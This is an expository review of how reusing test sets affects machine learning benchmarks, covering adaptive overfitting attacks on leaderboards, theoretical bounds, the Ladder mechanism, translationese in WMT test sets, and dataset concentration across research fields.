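The contestant in these examples never sees an answer, but every score depends on the hidden answers and so gives some information about them. On a yes-or-no test, a contestant could recover every answer from the scores alone. The contestant first submits "no" for every item, then changes one item to "yes" and checks whether the score rises or falls. Repeating this for each item reveals all 10,000 answers in 10,001 submissions. Feldman and colleagues cite older mathematical results showing that better-chosen submissions reduce the number required to the order of *n*/log *n* for a test with *n* items.

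Reporting less exact scores does not necessarily help. Kaggle rounded its scores to five decimal places at the time of Blum and Hardt's paper, but the gain from the majority-vote attack still grows with √(*k*/*n*) when each reported score is off by as much as 1/√*n*, or about 1.6 points for 4,000 items. Hiding the questions along with the answers does not help much either. Feldman and colleagues observe that such an attack can work without access to the test examples, because the contestant can submit programs that assign an arbitrary but consistent answer to any input, then combine them by majority vote.

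A new test set works only until somebody reuses it. *Information, Privacy and Stability in Adaptive Data Analysis* (2017) explains that once analysts have used a holdout set, any further hypotheses they test on it depend on the earlier results. *Climbing the Kaggle Leaderboard* (2017) recommends ranking contestants only on examples for which the organisers have never reported a score. Kaggle's private leaderboard meets this condition if nobody sees the private scores before the competition ends. The bound for fixed models then applies to the final ranking, and the organisers can use even a small private set to score a very large number of submissions.

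Contamination is a separate problem from feedback. Allouah and Duchi (2026), in *How Reusable Are Benchmarks with Richer Feedback?*, emphasise that feedback remains a problem when the test set is hidden and no test example has entered anyone's training data. They also describe attacks on benchmarks that rank models by several criteria at once.

### Can a better scoring method solve the problem?

The majority-vote attack works against leaderboards that report the plain test score. Dwork and colleagues showed that adding random noise to each reported score helps a great deal. The theory assumes an evaluator who has *n* examples and must answer questions about the population they came from, such as "what share of examples does this model get right?", to within a fixed margin. An analyst may choose each question after seeing the previous answers. Plain averages stay reliable for a number of questions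 roughly proportional to *n*, and suitable noise raises that number to roughly *n*².

Hardt and Ullman proved the first general limit, which is that no evaluator with realistic computing power can guarantee accurate answers to more than about *n*³ adaptive questions using a test set of *n* examples. Steinke and Ullman (2014), in *Interactive Fingerprinting Codes and the Hardness of Preventing False Discovery*, lowered the limit to about *n*², which matches what the noise method achieves. Answering *k* adaptive questions may therefore require a test set whose size grows with √*k*, whereas for questions fixed in advance it only has to grow with log *k*. *Fingerprinting Codes Meet Geometry* (2024) gives sharper bounds that account for the required accuracy and come close to what the best known methods achieve. These results leave out constants, so they don't give the number of submissions a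 particular test set can support.

The proofs use fingerprinting codes, which were invented to trace pirated copies of works such as films. A film company marks each customer's copy differently so that it can trace an illegal copy to the people who made it. In Hardt and Ullman's proof, the hidden examples correspond to the customers, and the evaluator's answers correspond to the illegal copy. The analyst asks roughly *n*² carefully designed questions and uses the answers to identify one hidden example. The analyst then leaves that example out of later questions and repeats the process until almost the whole sample has been identified. The evaluator then has almost no useful data left and has to give a badly wrong answer. Steinke and Ullman's version identifies the whole sample with about *n*² questions in total.

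These results depend on strong assumptions about the analyst and the data. The analyst knows the population the examples came from, but not which examples the evaluator holds. The analyst also encrypts the questions so that the evaluator can read them only for the examples in its own sample. This requires functions that are easy to compute but hard to reverse, which most cryptographers believe exist, and data with enough attributes. If the number of attributes is about *n*² or more, the limit applies even to an evaluator with unlimited computing power. Hardt and Ullman mention that real data can have far more attributes than examples, as in genetic studies, which may cover hundreds of patients and millions of positions in the genome.

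Elder objects that the earlier limits assume an analyst who already knows the population and so has nothing to learn from the data. In Elder's alternative model, the analyst and the evaluator start with the same information. A large family of scoring methods still fails in this model, but only after about *n*⁴ questions, so adaptive analysis may be easier in practice than the earlier limits suggest. Elder also objects that the majority-vote attack restricts what the evaluator can do, but this objection is weaker because most leaderboards do report only the plain score.

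Nissim, Stemmer and Tsfadia (2023), in *Adaptive Data Analysis in a Balanced Adversarial Model*, answered part of the objection. They separated the analyst from whoever chooses the population and allowed no information to pass between them. The limit of about *n*² questions still holds for evaluators with realistic computing power if public-key cryptography is secure. In their construction, every example contains a public key, which anyone can use to encrypt a message, and its own secret key. The analyst first learns the public key by asking ordinary questions about the data, then uses it to hide later questions. They also proved that no attack with this structure can defeat an evaluator with unlimited computing power, so that case remains open.

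The construction answers Elder's objection logically, but it makes the data even less like a real test set, because news sentences and photographs do not contain cryptographic keys. The majority-vote attack is more worrying for somebody who runs a leaderboard, because it works on any yes-or-no test and takes only a few lines of code.

### From the worst case to ordinary research

The proofs show that feedback from the scores can make a test set useless for measuring accuracy. It can also make the ranking wrong, since a contestant who exploits the scores will rank above others with better models. But the proofs concern the most damaging possible use of the scores, and most researchers are trying to build a better model. They submit far fewer random variations and ignore most of the information in the scores.

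Dwork and colleagues wrote that comparing Kaggle's public and final scores "frequently reveals significant overfitting", citing blog posts and forum discussions by contestants. Blum and Hardt found little sign of it in the one competition they examined in detail, in which 200 teams tried to predict the quality of photographs. Kaggle had scored 1,785 of the submissions on a public set of 3,600 examples. With that many submissions, the majority-vote attack could have raised the accuracy of random guessing to about 71% on a yes-or-no test of the same size. Yet the 50 leading entries did slightly worse on the public examples than on the private ones, a difference that chance could explain. Blum and Hardt chose those 50 by their private scores, so the comparison may understate overfitting among the entries that led the public ranking.

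Deliberate attacks can gain less on a realistic benchmark than on a yes-or-no test. Feldman and colleagues attacked ImageNet's 50,000 test images, starting from the predictions of a standard model that was about 75% accurate. Their best attack gained about 3 points with 5,000 submissions. On a yes-or-no test, random guessing with the same ratio of submissions to examples would gain about 10 points. Three points would still be a large advance on many leaderboards, but the attack required some sophistication, and Feldman and colleagues doubt a well-intentioned researcher would carry it out by accident.

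They also argue that test sets would be much less useful than they are if the worst-case bound described normal practice. That inference is reasonable, although a field that never collects fresh data would have difficulty noticing if its test set had become unreliable. Without fresh data or limits on feedback, the usual confidence interval no longer applies to a model that researchers developed in response to test scores. The score may still be accurate, depending on how the researchers used the feedback.

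## The view that ordinary research does little damage to a test set

More than 15,000 papers report results on CIFAR-10, a collection of tiny images in ten classes, according to Hardt's essay for the Max Planck Institute for Intelligent Systems. Its test set has only 10,000 images. If researchers had exploited their scores as fully as the worst case allows, the test set would have become useless long ago. But Roelofs and colleagues found little evidence of substantial overfitting in more than a hundred Kaggle competitions, and Recht and colleagues reached a similar conclusion about CIFAR-10 and ImageNet.

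Theorists have proposed several explanations, each based on something the worst-case proofs leave out. All but the oldest appeared after the first reassuring results, so their fit with those results is weak evidence for them. It matters more whether the proposed mechanism operates in real research and is strong enough to make a difference.

### Responding only to clear improvements

The oldest explanation comes from a rule for running leaderboards, the Ladder, which Blum and Hardt designed so that contestants learn only about clear improvements. The organiser chooses a step size, such as one percentage point. For each submission, the leaderboard then works as follows:

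1. It computes the test score and keeps it secret.
2. If the score beats the last published score by more than one step, the leaderboard publishes it, rounded to the nearest whole step.
3. Otherwise, the leaderboard repeats the last published score.

A run of six submissions might look like this:

| Submission | Secret test score | Needed for a new score | Published score |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 80.3% | any score | 80% |
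| 2 | 80.9% | above 81% | 80% |
| 3 | 79.6% | above 81% | 80% |
| 4 | 81.4% | above 81% | 81% |
| 5 | 81.9% | above 82% | 81% |
| 6 | 82.6% | above 82% | 83% |

Here all three submissions get the same answer. An ordinary leaderboard would show the contestant that the second did slightly better than the first and the third slightly worse, and the majority-vote attack needs those small differences.

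Like the bound for plain scores, the proof counts how many different models the contestant might have submitted. Under the Ladder, the answer to a submission is usually "no change". With a one-point step, the published score can rise only about 100 times, however many submissions there are, because it can't go above 100%. A list of those occasions and the new scores therefore contains everything the contestant has learned. The number of possible models is much smaller as a result, and a bound that covers all of them is much narrower. For *k* submissions and *n* examples, the error is at most of the order of

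( log(*kn*) / *n* )^(1/3)

Plain scores can be wrong by about √(*k*/*n*), while the Ladder's error bound depends on the logarithm of *k* instead of *k* itself. The Ladder avoids the general limits on adaptive questions because it estimates only the accuracy of the best model so far.

The guarantee is loose for a test set of realistic size. With 10,000 examples and the most favourable step size, the theorem limits the error to about 16 points after 1,000 submissions and 19 points after a million, with 95% confidence. The limit for plain scores is 68 points after 1,000 submissions. But the tighter limit requires a step of about 5 points, which would hide most real progress. *Climbing a shaky ladder* (Hardt, 2017) reduced the error from the order of 1/*n*^(1/3) to 1/*n*^0.4 by adding randomness. For 10,000 examples, that is a reduction from 4.6 to 2.5 points, ignoring constants and logarithms.

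Blum and Hardt also offer a more practical version with no fixed step. It publishes a new score only if it beats the previous best by more than one standard error of the difference between the two models. For models that score around 80% on the same 10,000 examples, that margin might be 0.4 points. They call this rule mainly heuristic, but it held up well when they attacked it. Among 1,000 random lists of answers, only seven or eight on average beat every earlier list, so the contestant has a handful of published scores to learn from instead of 1,000. When they applied the rule to the 1,785 submissions in Kaggle's photo-quality competition, only a few of the top ten entries changed places, and the differences between those entries were not statistically significant.

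Blum and Hardt suggest that the Ladder may also explain why reused test sets remain reliable when researchers don't use it. They write that analysts who use a test set only to check whether their latest model scores well above the previous best "effectively simulate our algorithm".

Research on WMT14 English-German only partly fits that description. Large gains such as the Transformer's did attract the most imitation. But many later papers reported improvements of a few tenths of a BLEU point, usually without a significance test, and the Ladder might not have released those scores. Researchers who tested all their variants on newstest2014 also saw the scores of the variants that failed, which the Ladder would have hidden. But a group that chose among its variants on a validation set, as So and colleagues did for the Evolved Transformer, learned less from the test set than the Ladder allows.

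A research field also contains many groups that can each follow their own scores. *Toward a Better Understanding of Leaderboard* (2015) finds that in a similar case, where one contestant has several accounts, the number of examples needed for a given accuracy grows in proportion to the number of accounts. If 100 groups each behaved like a separate account, the same guarantee would require about 100 times as many examples. The comparison with the Ladder is therefore most convincing when a whole field follows one record and ignores small changes in it.

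### Models that make the same mistakes

Suppose a test set contains unusually easy photographs of dogs. Every model that recognises dogs well will score too high, and by about the same amount. If 1,000 models make nearly the same mistakes, the chance that at least one of them has a badly wrong score is not much greater than for a single model. The standard bound adds up the 1,000 probabilities without accounting for this overlap.

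Mania and colleagues measured how often pairs of ImageNet models, drawn from a set of 66, agreed on an image, meaning that both were right or both were wrong. On average, a pair agreed on 85% of the images, compared with the 62% expected if their mistakes had been independent. All 66 models were right on 27.8% of the images and all were wrong on 4.7%, so about a third of the test set did not distinguish between any of the models.

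With this much agreement, ImageNet's 50,000 test images can be used to score about a million models to within one point, roughly four times as many as the standard bound allows. For a fixed number of models, this fourfold gain narrows the margin of error by only about 4%, because the margin depends on the logarithm of the number of models.

Mania and colleagues reach a far higher figure, about 100 million models, by assuming that all models get certain easy images right and make independent mistakes on the rest. Arora and Zhang (2021) object in *Rip van Winkle's Razor* that this assumption is hard to verify. It is not exactly true of ImageNet models, because they also make similar mistakes on harder images, but Mania and colleagues expect this extra similarity to raise the figure further. The fourfold gain does not depend on the assumption.

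These calculations cover models that researchers fixed before seeing any scores. When researchers see scores as they go, similarity between models can still greatly limit the error if a fairly small number of representative models can stand in for every model somebody might have submitted. In one such case, a hundredfold increase in submissions would multiply the error by about 3 instead of 10.

Mania and colleagues tested this condition on an automatic search for network designs on CIFAR-10, in which each choice depends on earlier results. They did not measure whether a whole research field meets it. Twenty randomly chosen designs from the search had an average accuracy of 96.8% and agreed on 97.5% of the images. If their errors were independent, models with that accuracy would agree on about 93.8%. Because of the extra agreement, about ten times as many models can be tested on the same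 test set as the standard bound allows.

Similarity between models also makes rankings more reliable, because shared mistakes cancel out in a comparison of two models. Progress is still possible, since two models that agree on 85% of images can differ in accuracy by as much as 15 points.

All this evidence comes from image classification, and Mania and colleagues leave open whether other tasks show the same pattern. Models' mistakes presumably become less similar when a field changes direction. For example, a Transformer and the recurrent networks it replaced probably differed more in their translation mistakes than two Transformers would. The protection that similarity provides may therefore be weakest when a comparison matters most.

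### Tests with many possible answers

Knowing that an answer is wrong reveals the right one on a yes-or-no item, but rules out only one of 1,000 possible labels for an ImageNet photograph. The scores of random guesses also carry less information with 1,000 labels. A random list of labels gets about 50 of the 50,000 images right, and its score typically varies by only 0.014 percentage points, compared with 0.22 points on a yes-or-no test of the same size.

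Feldman and colleagues proved that, when the number of submissions is limited, an attacker on a test with *m* possible answers per question needs at least about *m* times as many submissions to inflate a score as much as on a yes-or-no test. With 1,000 possible labels, the attacker needs about 1,000 times as many submissions, which is surprising because recording the correct label takes only about ten times as much information as recording a yes or no.

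For ImageNet, however, the result applies only up to about *n*/*m* = 50,000/1,000 = 50 submissions. Beyond that, the theorem allows inflation to grow roughly in proportion to *k*/*n*. Feldman and colleagues describe an attack that nearly achieves this growth, but it requires access to the test images and, in general, an impractical amount of computing. Their practical attack, a weighted vote among random submissions, gains much less. They left a gap between the best attack and the theoretical limit, and *Optimal multiclass overfitting by sequence reconstruction from Hamming queries* (2019) later determined how much overfitting is possible.

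The theory also assumes that the attacker knows nothing about the right answers, whereas real researchers start with a good model. If the correct label is usually one of the model's two best guesses, the attacker can ignore the other 998, and the problem is close to a yes-or-no test again. Narrowing the choice this way was the most effective strategy Feldman and colleagues tried, but it too gained only about 3 points.

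Their experiment is better evidence of protection on ImageNet than their theorem is. Arora and Zhang similarly call the theorem's data unnatural and its relevance to real datasets unclear. A multiple-choice test with four options would get little of this protection anyway. The theorem does not cover BLEU, which has no fixed list of possible answers and does not count correct ones.

### Short memories and short recipes

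The worst-case analyst remembers and uses every score. *Natural Analysts in Adaptive Data Analysis* (Zrnic and Hardt, 2019) considers more forgetful analysts. The paper represents what an analyst knows as a set of numbers that changes after each result, and it limits how strongly old or new results can affect those numbers.

For a "progressive" analyst, who favours recent results, the influence of earlier knowledge shrinks by a factor *λ* in each round. If *λ* is 0.5, a result has lost 99.9% of its influence after ten rounds. If *λ* is 0.9, about 35% remains. An analyst like this behaves almost like one who remembers only a fixed number of recent results, so the error grows only with the logarithm of the number of questions. The square of the error bound is proportional to

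*K* = log(1/(1 − *λ*)) / log(1/*λ*)

which is 1 for *λ* = 0.5, about 22 for 0.9 and about 458 for 0.99. As *λ* approaches 1, the protection disappears. Zrnic and Hardt have a similar result for "conservative" analysts, who give early results more weight and respond less and less to new ones, though it relies on an evaluator that adds noise to the answers.

No one knows what *λ* would be for a research field. Arora and Zhang regard the idea as untestable, and add that it doesn't help researchers avoid or notice overfitting. Test results can also influence researchers who don't remember them or never saw them. A group that adopts the Transformer, for example, inherits choices that other researchers kept partly because of their scores on newstest2014.

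Arora and Zhang measure this inheritance directly by how much information it takes to describe the finished model. At most 2^*b* descriptions have exactly *b* bits, so a bound that covers all of them also covers the published model, no matter how many scores people looked at while developing it. The error is at most of the order of √(*b*/*n*). The majority-vote attack is consistent with this bound. Its final entry takes 1,000 bits to describe, one for each random list the contestant kept or reversed. That allows an error of about 19 points on 10,000 examples, and the attack gains 10.

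A modern network has millions of adjustable numbers, so listing them all would make the bound useless. Arora and Zhang count only the recipe that another expert would need to train an equally good network. The random starting values do not count, because a sound recipe works for most of them. Like Rip van Winkle, who slept for twenty years, the imaginary expert knows everything that was known when the test set was created and nothing discovered since. The instruction "train with momentum 0.9" is enough, because momentum is an older technique. Batch normalization came later, and researchers may have adopted it because it raised scores on popular test sets, so the recipe must explain it in full.

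The recipe for ResNet-152, a well-known ImageNet model, takes between 426 and 1,032 bits. The lower figure, equal to about 53 characters of ordinary computer text, is for a reader who already knows AlexNet, the network that won the 2012 ImageNet competition. AlexNet's developers may have designed it without using the 2012 test data. ResNet-152 had a measured error of 4.49%, the share of images for which the right label was not among its five best guesses. With 95% confidence, its true error is at most 7.39% using the 426-bit count and at most 9.49% using the 1,032-bit count.

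These are upper limits, and the true error may be much closer to the measured 4.49%. They rule out the extreme overfitting that the worst-case theory allows, but they are too loose to support a ranking. DenseNet-264, another model that Arora and Zhang examined, had a measured error of 5.29%, only 0.8 points more than ResNet-152, and the uncertainty about each model is several times that gap. The method also requires researchers to publish a recipe that others can reproduce, and the result depends on how one counts the recipe's bits. Its advantage is that it makes no assumption about how researchers behaved, so the bound holds even if thousands of groups tuned their models on the test set, as long as the final recipe is short.

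### Benchmarks with more than one kind of winner

According to Allouah and Duchi, Hardt's book *The Emerging Science of Machine Learning Benchmarks* (2026) is a recent statement of the view that test sets survive because researchers respond mainly to clear improvements. But an essay introducing the book for the Max Planck Institute for Intelligent Systems says that benchmarks "shouldn't have worked and, yet, they did", and that researchers got away with neglecting the theory mostly by luck. The essay also limits this success to the period when a benchmark tested one task. Benchmarks that combine many tasks into one ranking are less stable, and adding a few weak models can change the order of the leading ones.

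Allouah and Duchi show that having many tasks also weakens the Ladder argument. Suppose three models arrive in turn. The first scores 90% on one task and 10% on another, the second scores 60% on both, and the third scores 10% on the first task and 90% on the second. On a leaderboard that shows only the average, the second model sets a record of 60%, and the third doesn't change the record because it averages 50%. But if users can weight the tasks as they like, the third model is the best one for anyone who cares only about the second task. The leaderboard therefore has to show it, and developers learn something about the test set from that.

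The number of models that can each lead by a clear margin under some weighting can grow exponentially with the number of criteria. With about log *k* criteria, nearly every one of *k* submissions can be the best under someone's weighting, and the Ladder's filter then lets almost all of them through.

Allouah and Duchi calculated how large a test set must be to track the best score under every weighting of the criteria to a fixed accuracy. If the number of criteria stays fixed, the required size grows with log *k*, where *k* is the number of submissions, as it does for a single score. If there are about log *k* criteria or more, it grows with √*k*, the same rate as for arbitrary adaptive questions. Going from 1,000 to 100,000 submissions would then require a test set ten times as large, compared with about 1.7 times under logarithmic growth. The theorem leaves out constants, so we can't use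 it to calculate how many criteria are too many for a particular benchmark. But even for a million submissions, log *k* is only about 14, and many benchmarks for language models have ten or more tasks.

Hiding the scores and naming only the best model would not remove the problem. Limiting the weightings would help more. If users could compare models on only one criterion at a time, the required test set size would not grow at the √*k* rate until there were about as many criteria as submissions.

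To see whether the problem could arise on real data, Allouah and Duchi attacked saved results from four language-model benchmarks. They split the questions in each task into three parts, using the first to choose two existing models with different strengths, the second as the leaderboard's test set, and the third to check the outcome. Each submission was a "router", a random rule that sends some questions to one model and the rest to the other. They submitted 32,768 routers to three of the benchmarks and 2,048 to LiveBench, then built a final router by majority vote among the routers that had produced useful feedback.

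They compared two kinds of feedback. In one, the leaderboard published a router's average score only if it set a new record. In the other, it published the router's score on every task unless an earlier submission had done at least as well on every task and better on at least one. They repeated the experiment 250 times for each benchmark. A false winner is a final router that ranks first on the leaderboard's questions but not on the questions kept for checking.

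| Benchmark | Score gap, several criteria | Score gap, single score | False winners, several criteria | False winners, single score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HELM Capabilities | 6.4 points | 3.9 points | 93.2% | 56.0% |
| LiveBench | 10.5 points | 7.2 points | 88.4% | 76.0% |
| HELM Lite | 4.6 points | 2.0 points | 99.2% | 0.8% |
| Open LLM Leaderboard | 11.9 points | 3.5 points | 100% | 61.2% |
| Average | 8.4 points | 4.1 points | 95.2% | 48.5% |

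The score gap is the largest difference within a trial between the best published score and the best score on the held-out questions. The table gives its 90th percentile, which only one trial in ten exceeded, so a typical gap was smaller. The final router did not rank first on the held-out questions in any trial.

Single-score feedback produced false winners in almost half the trials. But that leaderboard published every new record, however small, whereas the Ladder requires a margin. When Allouah and Duchi required an improvement of more than half a point on HELM Capabilities, false winners fell to 8.4% of trials with a single score and to 66.8% with several criteria. A larger margin reduced them further but hid some real improvements.

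The experiment shows that richer feedback can badly distort a leaderboard when someone deliberately exploits it. Allouah and Duchi say they leave open whether this happens in normal work. Developers' models may be similar enough, or their use of the scores limited enough, to keep the inflation small. The experiment has little bearing on newstest2014, where researchers mostly competed on one BLEU score. It matters more for language models, whose developers can see results on many tasks and have strong commercial reasons to improve their rankings. Allouah and Duchi suggest that to find out how much harm ordinary development does, researchers would have to trace which comparisons influenced later models and check whether the gains persist on fresh data.

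## The view that relying on one test set misdirects research even without overfitting

Critics of relying on one test set worry less about inflated scores than about which methods a field develops or abandons because of that test. Even if reuse had not inflated any scores on newstest2014, the WMT14 English-German test set, researchers could still draw the wrong conclusions from it. They usually want to know which method translates best in general, but the test covers one language pair and one kind of text, and most groups trained on about 4.5 million sentence pairs.

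In 2014 WMT tested ten translation directions and ran a separate task on medical texts, so it was not presenting English-German news as representative of all translation. Bojar and colleagues say they added Hindi partly because it is more distant from English and has much less training data, about 290,000 sentence pairs plus some Wikipedia headlines. Researchers later settled mainly on English-German and English-French.

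### When 4.5 million sentence pairs stopped being a lot

By 2020, WMT supplied roughly 50 million English-German sentence pairs, about eleven times as many as in 2014, and hundreds of millions of untranslated sentences in each language. Many researchers still described experiments on the 2014 data as "large-scale" or "high-resource". Müller (2020), in *Using old training data or test sets*, objects that such labels go out of date. Results from a tenth of the available data do not show how systems trained on all of it would behave.

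The amount of training data matters because it can change which method is better. For example, one method might have rules of German grammar built in, while another must learn them from examples. With 4.5 million sentence pairs, the first might score 28 BLEU and the second 27. With 50 million, the second may have learned those rules and more, and score 33 while the first scores 32. Researchers who use only the smaller collection would keep refining the wrong method, even if they avoided overfitting to the test set.

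Müller does not give a measured case of two methods changing places like this, so the argument shows that results may fail to carry over, but not how often. Müller's example is a study of vocabulary variety in machine translations. One of the systems studied lacked byte-pair encoding, a technique that splits rare words into pieces and is used in almost all current systems. Müller expects this technique to make vocabulary more varied. If so, the study's findings about that system may not carry over to the systems people actually use.

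### Test sentences that are themselves translations

Half of the English in newstest2014 is translated text, which linguists call translationese because it differs from text originally written in the language. Translationese tends to be simpler, more standardised and more explicit, and it keeps traces of the source language. WMT saved money by building its test sets this way, since the same sentence pairs could test both English-to-German and German-to-English translation. But people who use an English-to-German system seldom need to translate English that was itself translated from German.

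The original language of the test sentences can determine which translation system scores higher. *On The Evaluation of Machine Translation Systems Trained With Back-Translation* compared a Transformer trained with back-translation to one trained without it, using 500 newstest2014 sentences originally written in English and 500 originally written in German. Professional translators also rated the output on a scale where zero is a rater's average and higher is better.

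| Original language of the sentences | BLEU without back-translation | BLEU with it | Human rating without it | Human rating with it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| English | 33.7 | 32.3 | −0.18 | −0.05 |
| German | 31.3 | 38.9 | −0.01 | 0.10 |

Back-translation slightly lowers BLEU scores on text originally written in English and greatly raises them on text originally written in German. The translators preferred it on both, by similar amounts. The reference translations probably explain the disagreement. Back-translation trains a system on German written by Germans, so its output sounds more natural. That output overlaps more with the references for German originals, which are also natural German, but not with the references for English originals, which are translators' German. When the researchers replaced the natural German references with translated ones, back-translation's lead on German originals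 shrank from 7.6 points to 2.3.

Researchers who trusted BLEU and tested only on English originals might therefore have abandoned a useful method. The translated half of newstest2014 correctly showed an improvement, but the size of the measured gain depended heavily on the mix of original and translated sentences.

Graham, Haddow and Koehn (2019), in *Translationese in Machine Translation Evaluation*, looked for similar effects among systems entered in WMT competitions from 2015 to 2018. On average, human judges scored English-German systems 6.5 points higher, out of 100, on sentences originally written in German. BLEU scores were 6.3 points lower on those sentences, although BLEU scores on different sentences are hard to compare.

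A uniform bonus would not change the ranking, so Graham and colleagues also ranked the systems separately on each half of the test set. They compared the two rankings with Kendall's *τ*, the share of system pairs in the same order in both rankings minus the share in opposite orders. For English-German, *τ* with BLEU scores ranged from 0.42 to 0.72 over the four years, which means that 14% to 29% of the pairs were in opposite orders. With human scores, available for 2017 and 2018, *τ* was 0.77 and 0.85, so about one pair in ten was in opposite orders.

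The most extreme case was Turkish to English in 2018, where the correlation between BLEU scores on the two halves was only 0.106. The rank correlation was 0.2 across six systems, meaning the two halves ordered 9 of the 15 pairs of systems the same way and 6 differently. English to Russian in 2016 had a slightly lower rank correlation, 0.18. Some disagreement would arise between any two halves of a test set, because each has a limited number of sentences and many systems score close together. Graham and colleagues' comparison does not separate this chance variation from the effect of translationese.

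*The Effect of Translationese in Machine Translation Test Sets* (Zhang and Toral, 2019) used human scores for 17 translation directions from 2016 to 2018 to examine how results would change if WMT removed the translated half of its test sets. The best English-German system of 2017 scored 72.9 on the whole test set, 67.8 on English originals and 77.3 on translated English. In nearly every other direction, the best systems also scored lower on original text and higher on translated text. Rankings changed too, though most systems stayed within the same group of statistical ties. The largest jump was by PROMT's rule-based Russian-to-English system, which scored higher on original text while most systems scored lower, and rose from fifth place to a shared first.

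Zhang and Toral also found that better systems were less affected, so the problem may shrink as translation improves. But it can still affect large claims. In 2018, Hassan and colleagues reported that their Chinese-to-English systems had matched human translators. Graham and colleagues split the published ratings by the original language of the text. Human translations scored higher than the best system on text originally written in Chinese (67.1 to 64.8), but lower on text that had been translated into Chinese from English (70.0 to 73.8). Each half contained only about 90 distinct sentences, too few to settle whether the systems had matched human translators.

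WMT switched to test sentences originally written in the source language in 2019. Groups that kept using newstest2014 kept the translated half.

### How few datasets a field uses

Newstest2014 could be an unusual case. *Reduced, Reused and Recycled* (Koch, Denton and colleagues, 2021) examined how far machine learning as a whole relies on a few datasets, using Papers With Code, an online catalogue that links papers to the datasets they use. The main analysis covered 26,691 papers and 133 tasks, such as sentiment analysis or face recognition.

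They measured concentration with the Gini coefficient, which economists use for income inequality. If *x*ᵢ is the number of times researchers on a task used dataset *i*, *n* the number of datasets and *x̄* the average number of uses, then

*G* = Σᵢ Σⱼ |*x*ᵢ − *x*ⱼ| / (2*n*²*x̄*)

Koch and colleagues multiply the Gini coefficient by *n*/(*n* − 1), where *n* is the number of datasets, to correct for small samples. A value of 0 means researchers use all datasets equally, and 1 means they use only one. Suppose a task has five datasets and 100 recorded uses, with 68 for one dataset and 8 for each of the others. The Gini coefficient is 0.48, and the correction raises it to 0.60, which was the median for a task in 2020. After adjusting for the size and age of each task, Koch and colleagues estimated that the coefficient rose by 0.113 between 2015 and 2020.

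Many researchers also borrowed datasets built for other tasks. Only 7.5% of papers on image generation used a dataset made for that purpose. Across the catalogue, twelve institutions had introduced the datasets behind more than half of 43,140 recorded uses, with a dataset counted each time a paper relied on it. Koch and colleagues suggest that this concentration gives a few wealthy companies, universities and government bodies influence over which questions researchers study, but they did not test whether it does.

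The evidence is weaker for language research, which includes translation. Its researchers borrowed datasets less often and built more of their own. Concentration grew more slowly, and whether the statistical analysis showed any growth depended on the version used. The catalogue also includes datasets used for training, so it measures reliance on particular test sets only indirectly.

### How the choice of tasks picks the winner

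Dehghani, Tay and colleagues (2021), in *The Benchmark Lottery*, argue that a method is recognised as good only if it suits the tests its field happens to favour. They used published results for several collections of tasks to recalculate the rankings with some tasks left out.

One of these collections, Long Range Arena, compares eleven models from the Transformer family on long inputs. Its tasks include classifying and retrieving texts, classifying images, solving nested list calculations called ListOps, and deciding whether a path connects two points in a picture. The overall score is an average across tasks, and the top three models change depending on which tasks are included.

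| Tasks in the average | First | Second | Third |
|---|---|---|---|
| All | BigBird | Transformer | Longformer |
| All except the path task | Transformer | BigBird | Longformer |
| All except ListOps | Sparse Transformer | Performer | BigBird |
| ListOps only | Reformer | Synthesizer | Transformer |

If Long Range Arena had left out its path task, the original Transformer would have beaten all the newer designs meant to improve on it. If the benchmark had left out ListOps instead, the Transformer would have dropped out of the top three. BigBird has the highest average score but does not come first on any task. Averaging favors models that do fairly well on everything, which may not be what someone with one particular application needs.

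The same thing happened with SuperGLUE, a set of eight language-understanding tasks. Ranking more than 55 models on each of the 70 possible selections of four tasks produced six different winners. Dehghani and colleagues count every change of order, however small the difference in scores, so some of the changes may be noise. In a comparison of ten designs, three never reached the top five under any of the task selections they list, so a collection of tasks can reliably identify poor designs even if it cannot identify the best one.

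Researchers also tune the design that wins on a benchmark, publish its code and build on its settings, so it improves further, and a new approach has to compete with years of this work. Reviewers add to the pressure on new approaches by asking for results on the usual benchmark. Dehghani and colleagues therefore ask how much progress researchers could have made by putting the same effort into a different kind of model.

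### Evidence from current benchmarks

Translation researchers now test on more languages. *Omnilingual MT* (2026) describes the WMT sets as the de facto standard, but also reports results on several other collections, including FLORES+, which covers more than 220 languages and three kinds of text. A test set this broad can still favour one kind of source material. *Languages Still Left Behind* (Taguchi, Mai and colleagues, 2025) found that many FLORES+ sentences depend on specialised or culturally specific English terms. The annotator for Jinghpaw, a language of northern Myanmar, knew no accepted word for a "pit stop" in motor racing, or for spring as one of four seasons.

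Taguchi and colleagues trained Jinghpaw translation systems on good, natural translations. These systems did poorly on FLORES+ but much better than their rivals on a test set the researchers built from more relevant text. A group that relied on FLORES+ alone would have rejected the better training data. But an annotator judged only one of the first 50 Jinghpaw reference translations in FLORES+ correct, so good systems may also have lost points for differing from bad references.

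Recent studies of language models find that overall rankings stay fairly stable when a benchmark's questions change, but the order of models with close scores can change. In *Are Near-Tied LLM Rankings Robust to Family-DIF-Guided Benchmark Recomposition?*, Zheng and Yang (2026) rescored models on five benchmarks using only questions that did not seem to favour particular model families, while keeping the mix of topics and difficulty the same. Kendall's *τ* between the old and new rankings was between 0.90 and 0.95, so at least 95% of pairs kept their order. Models with nearly equal scores could still change places, and Zheng and Yang advise against trusting a lead of less than one point without checking it on other selections of questions. Changing the mix of questions has larger effects. In *Benchmarks Are Not Atomic* (2025), it moved a model's accuracy over a range averaging 3.4 points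 in English and 5.0 in Korean.

*Safety Benchmarks as Measurement Instruments* (2026) reports a similar pattern in a ranking of 13 models by how often they gave unsafe answers. When the researchers changed the benchmark or scoring method, the models at the top and bottom mostly stayed there, while those in the middle changed rank the most.

Rankings can change much more when two benchmarks measure different abilities under the same name. *Reliability without Validity* (2026) compares 21 language models as judges of other models' answers. Llama 3.3 70B came fifth on MT-Bench, which measures agreement with human preferences, and nineteenth on JudgeBench, which measures whether a judge recognises the correct answer. Only two models stayed in the top three on all three of the study's benchmarks. Scores on MT-Bench were close together, which exaggerates the changes in rank. Even so, a developer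 who relied on that benchmark alone could choose a judge that often prefers wrong answers.

### The case for a common yardstick

Koch and colleagues recount that government funders introduced shared tests to the field after the "AI winter" of the 1980s to assess more accurately what their grants had achieved. With a shared test, one wealthy institution can pay for a dataset that everyone else uses for free. A single agreed measure also makes it easy to check whether a new method is an advance, without waiting for peer reviewers or theorists to agree on its merits. If every group chose its own test, each could choose one that suited its method, a problem Dehghani and colleagues describe in research on recommender systems, where no standard set of tests exists.

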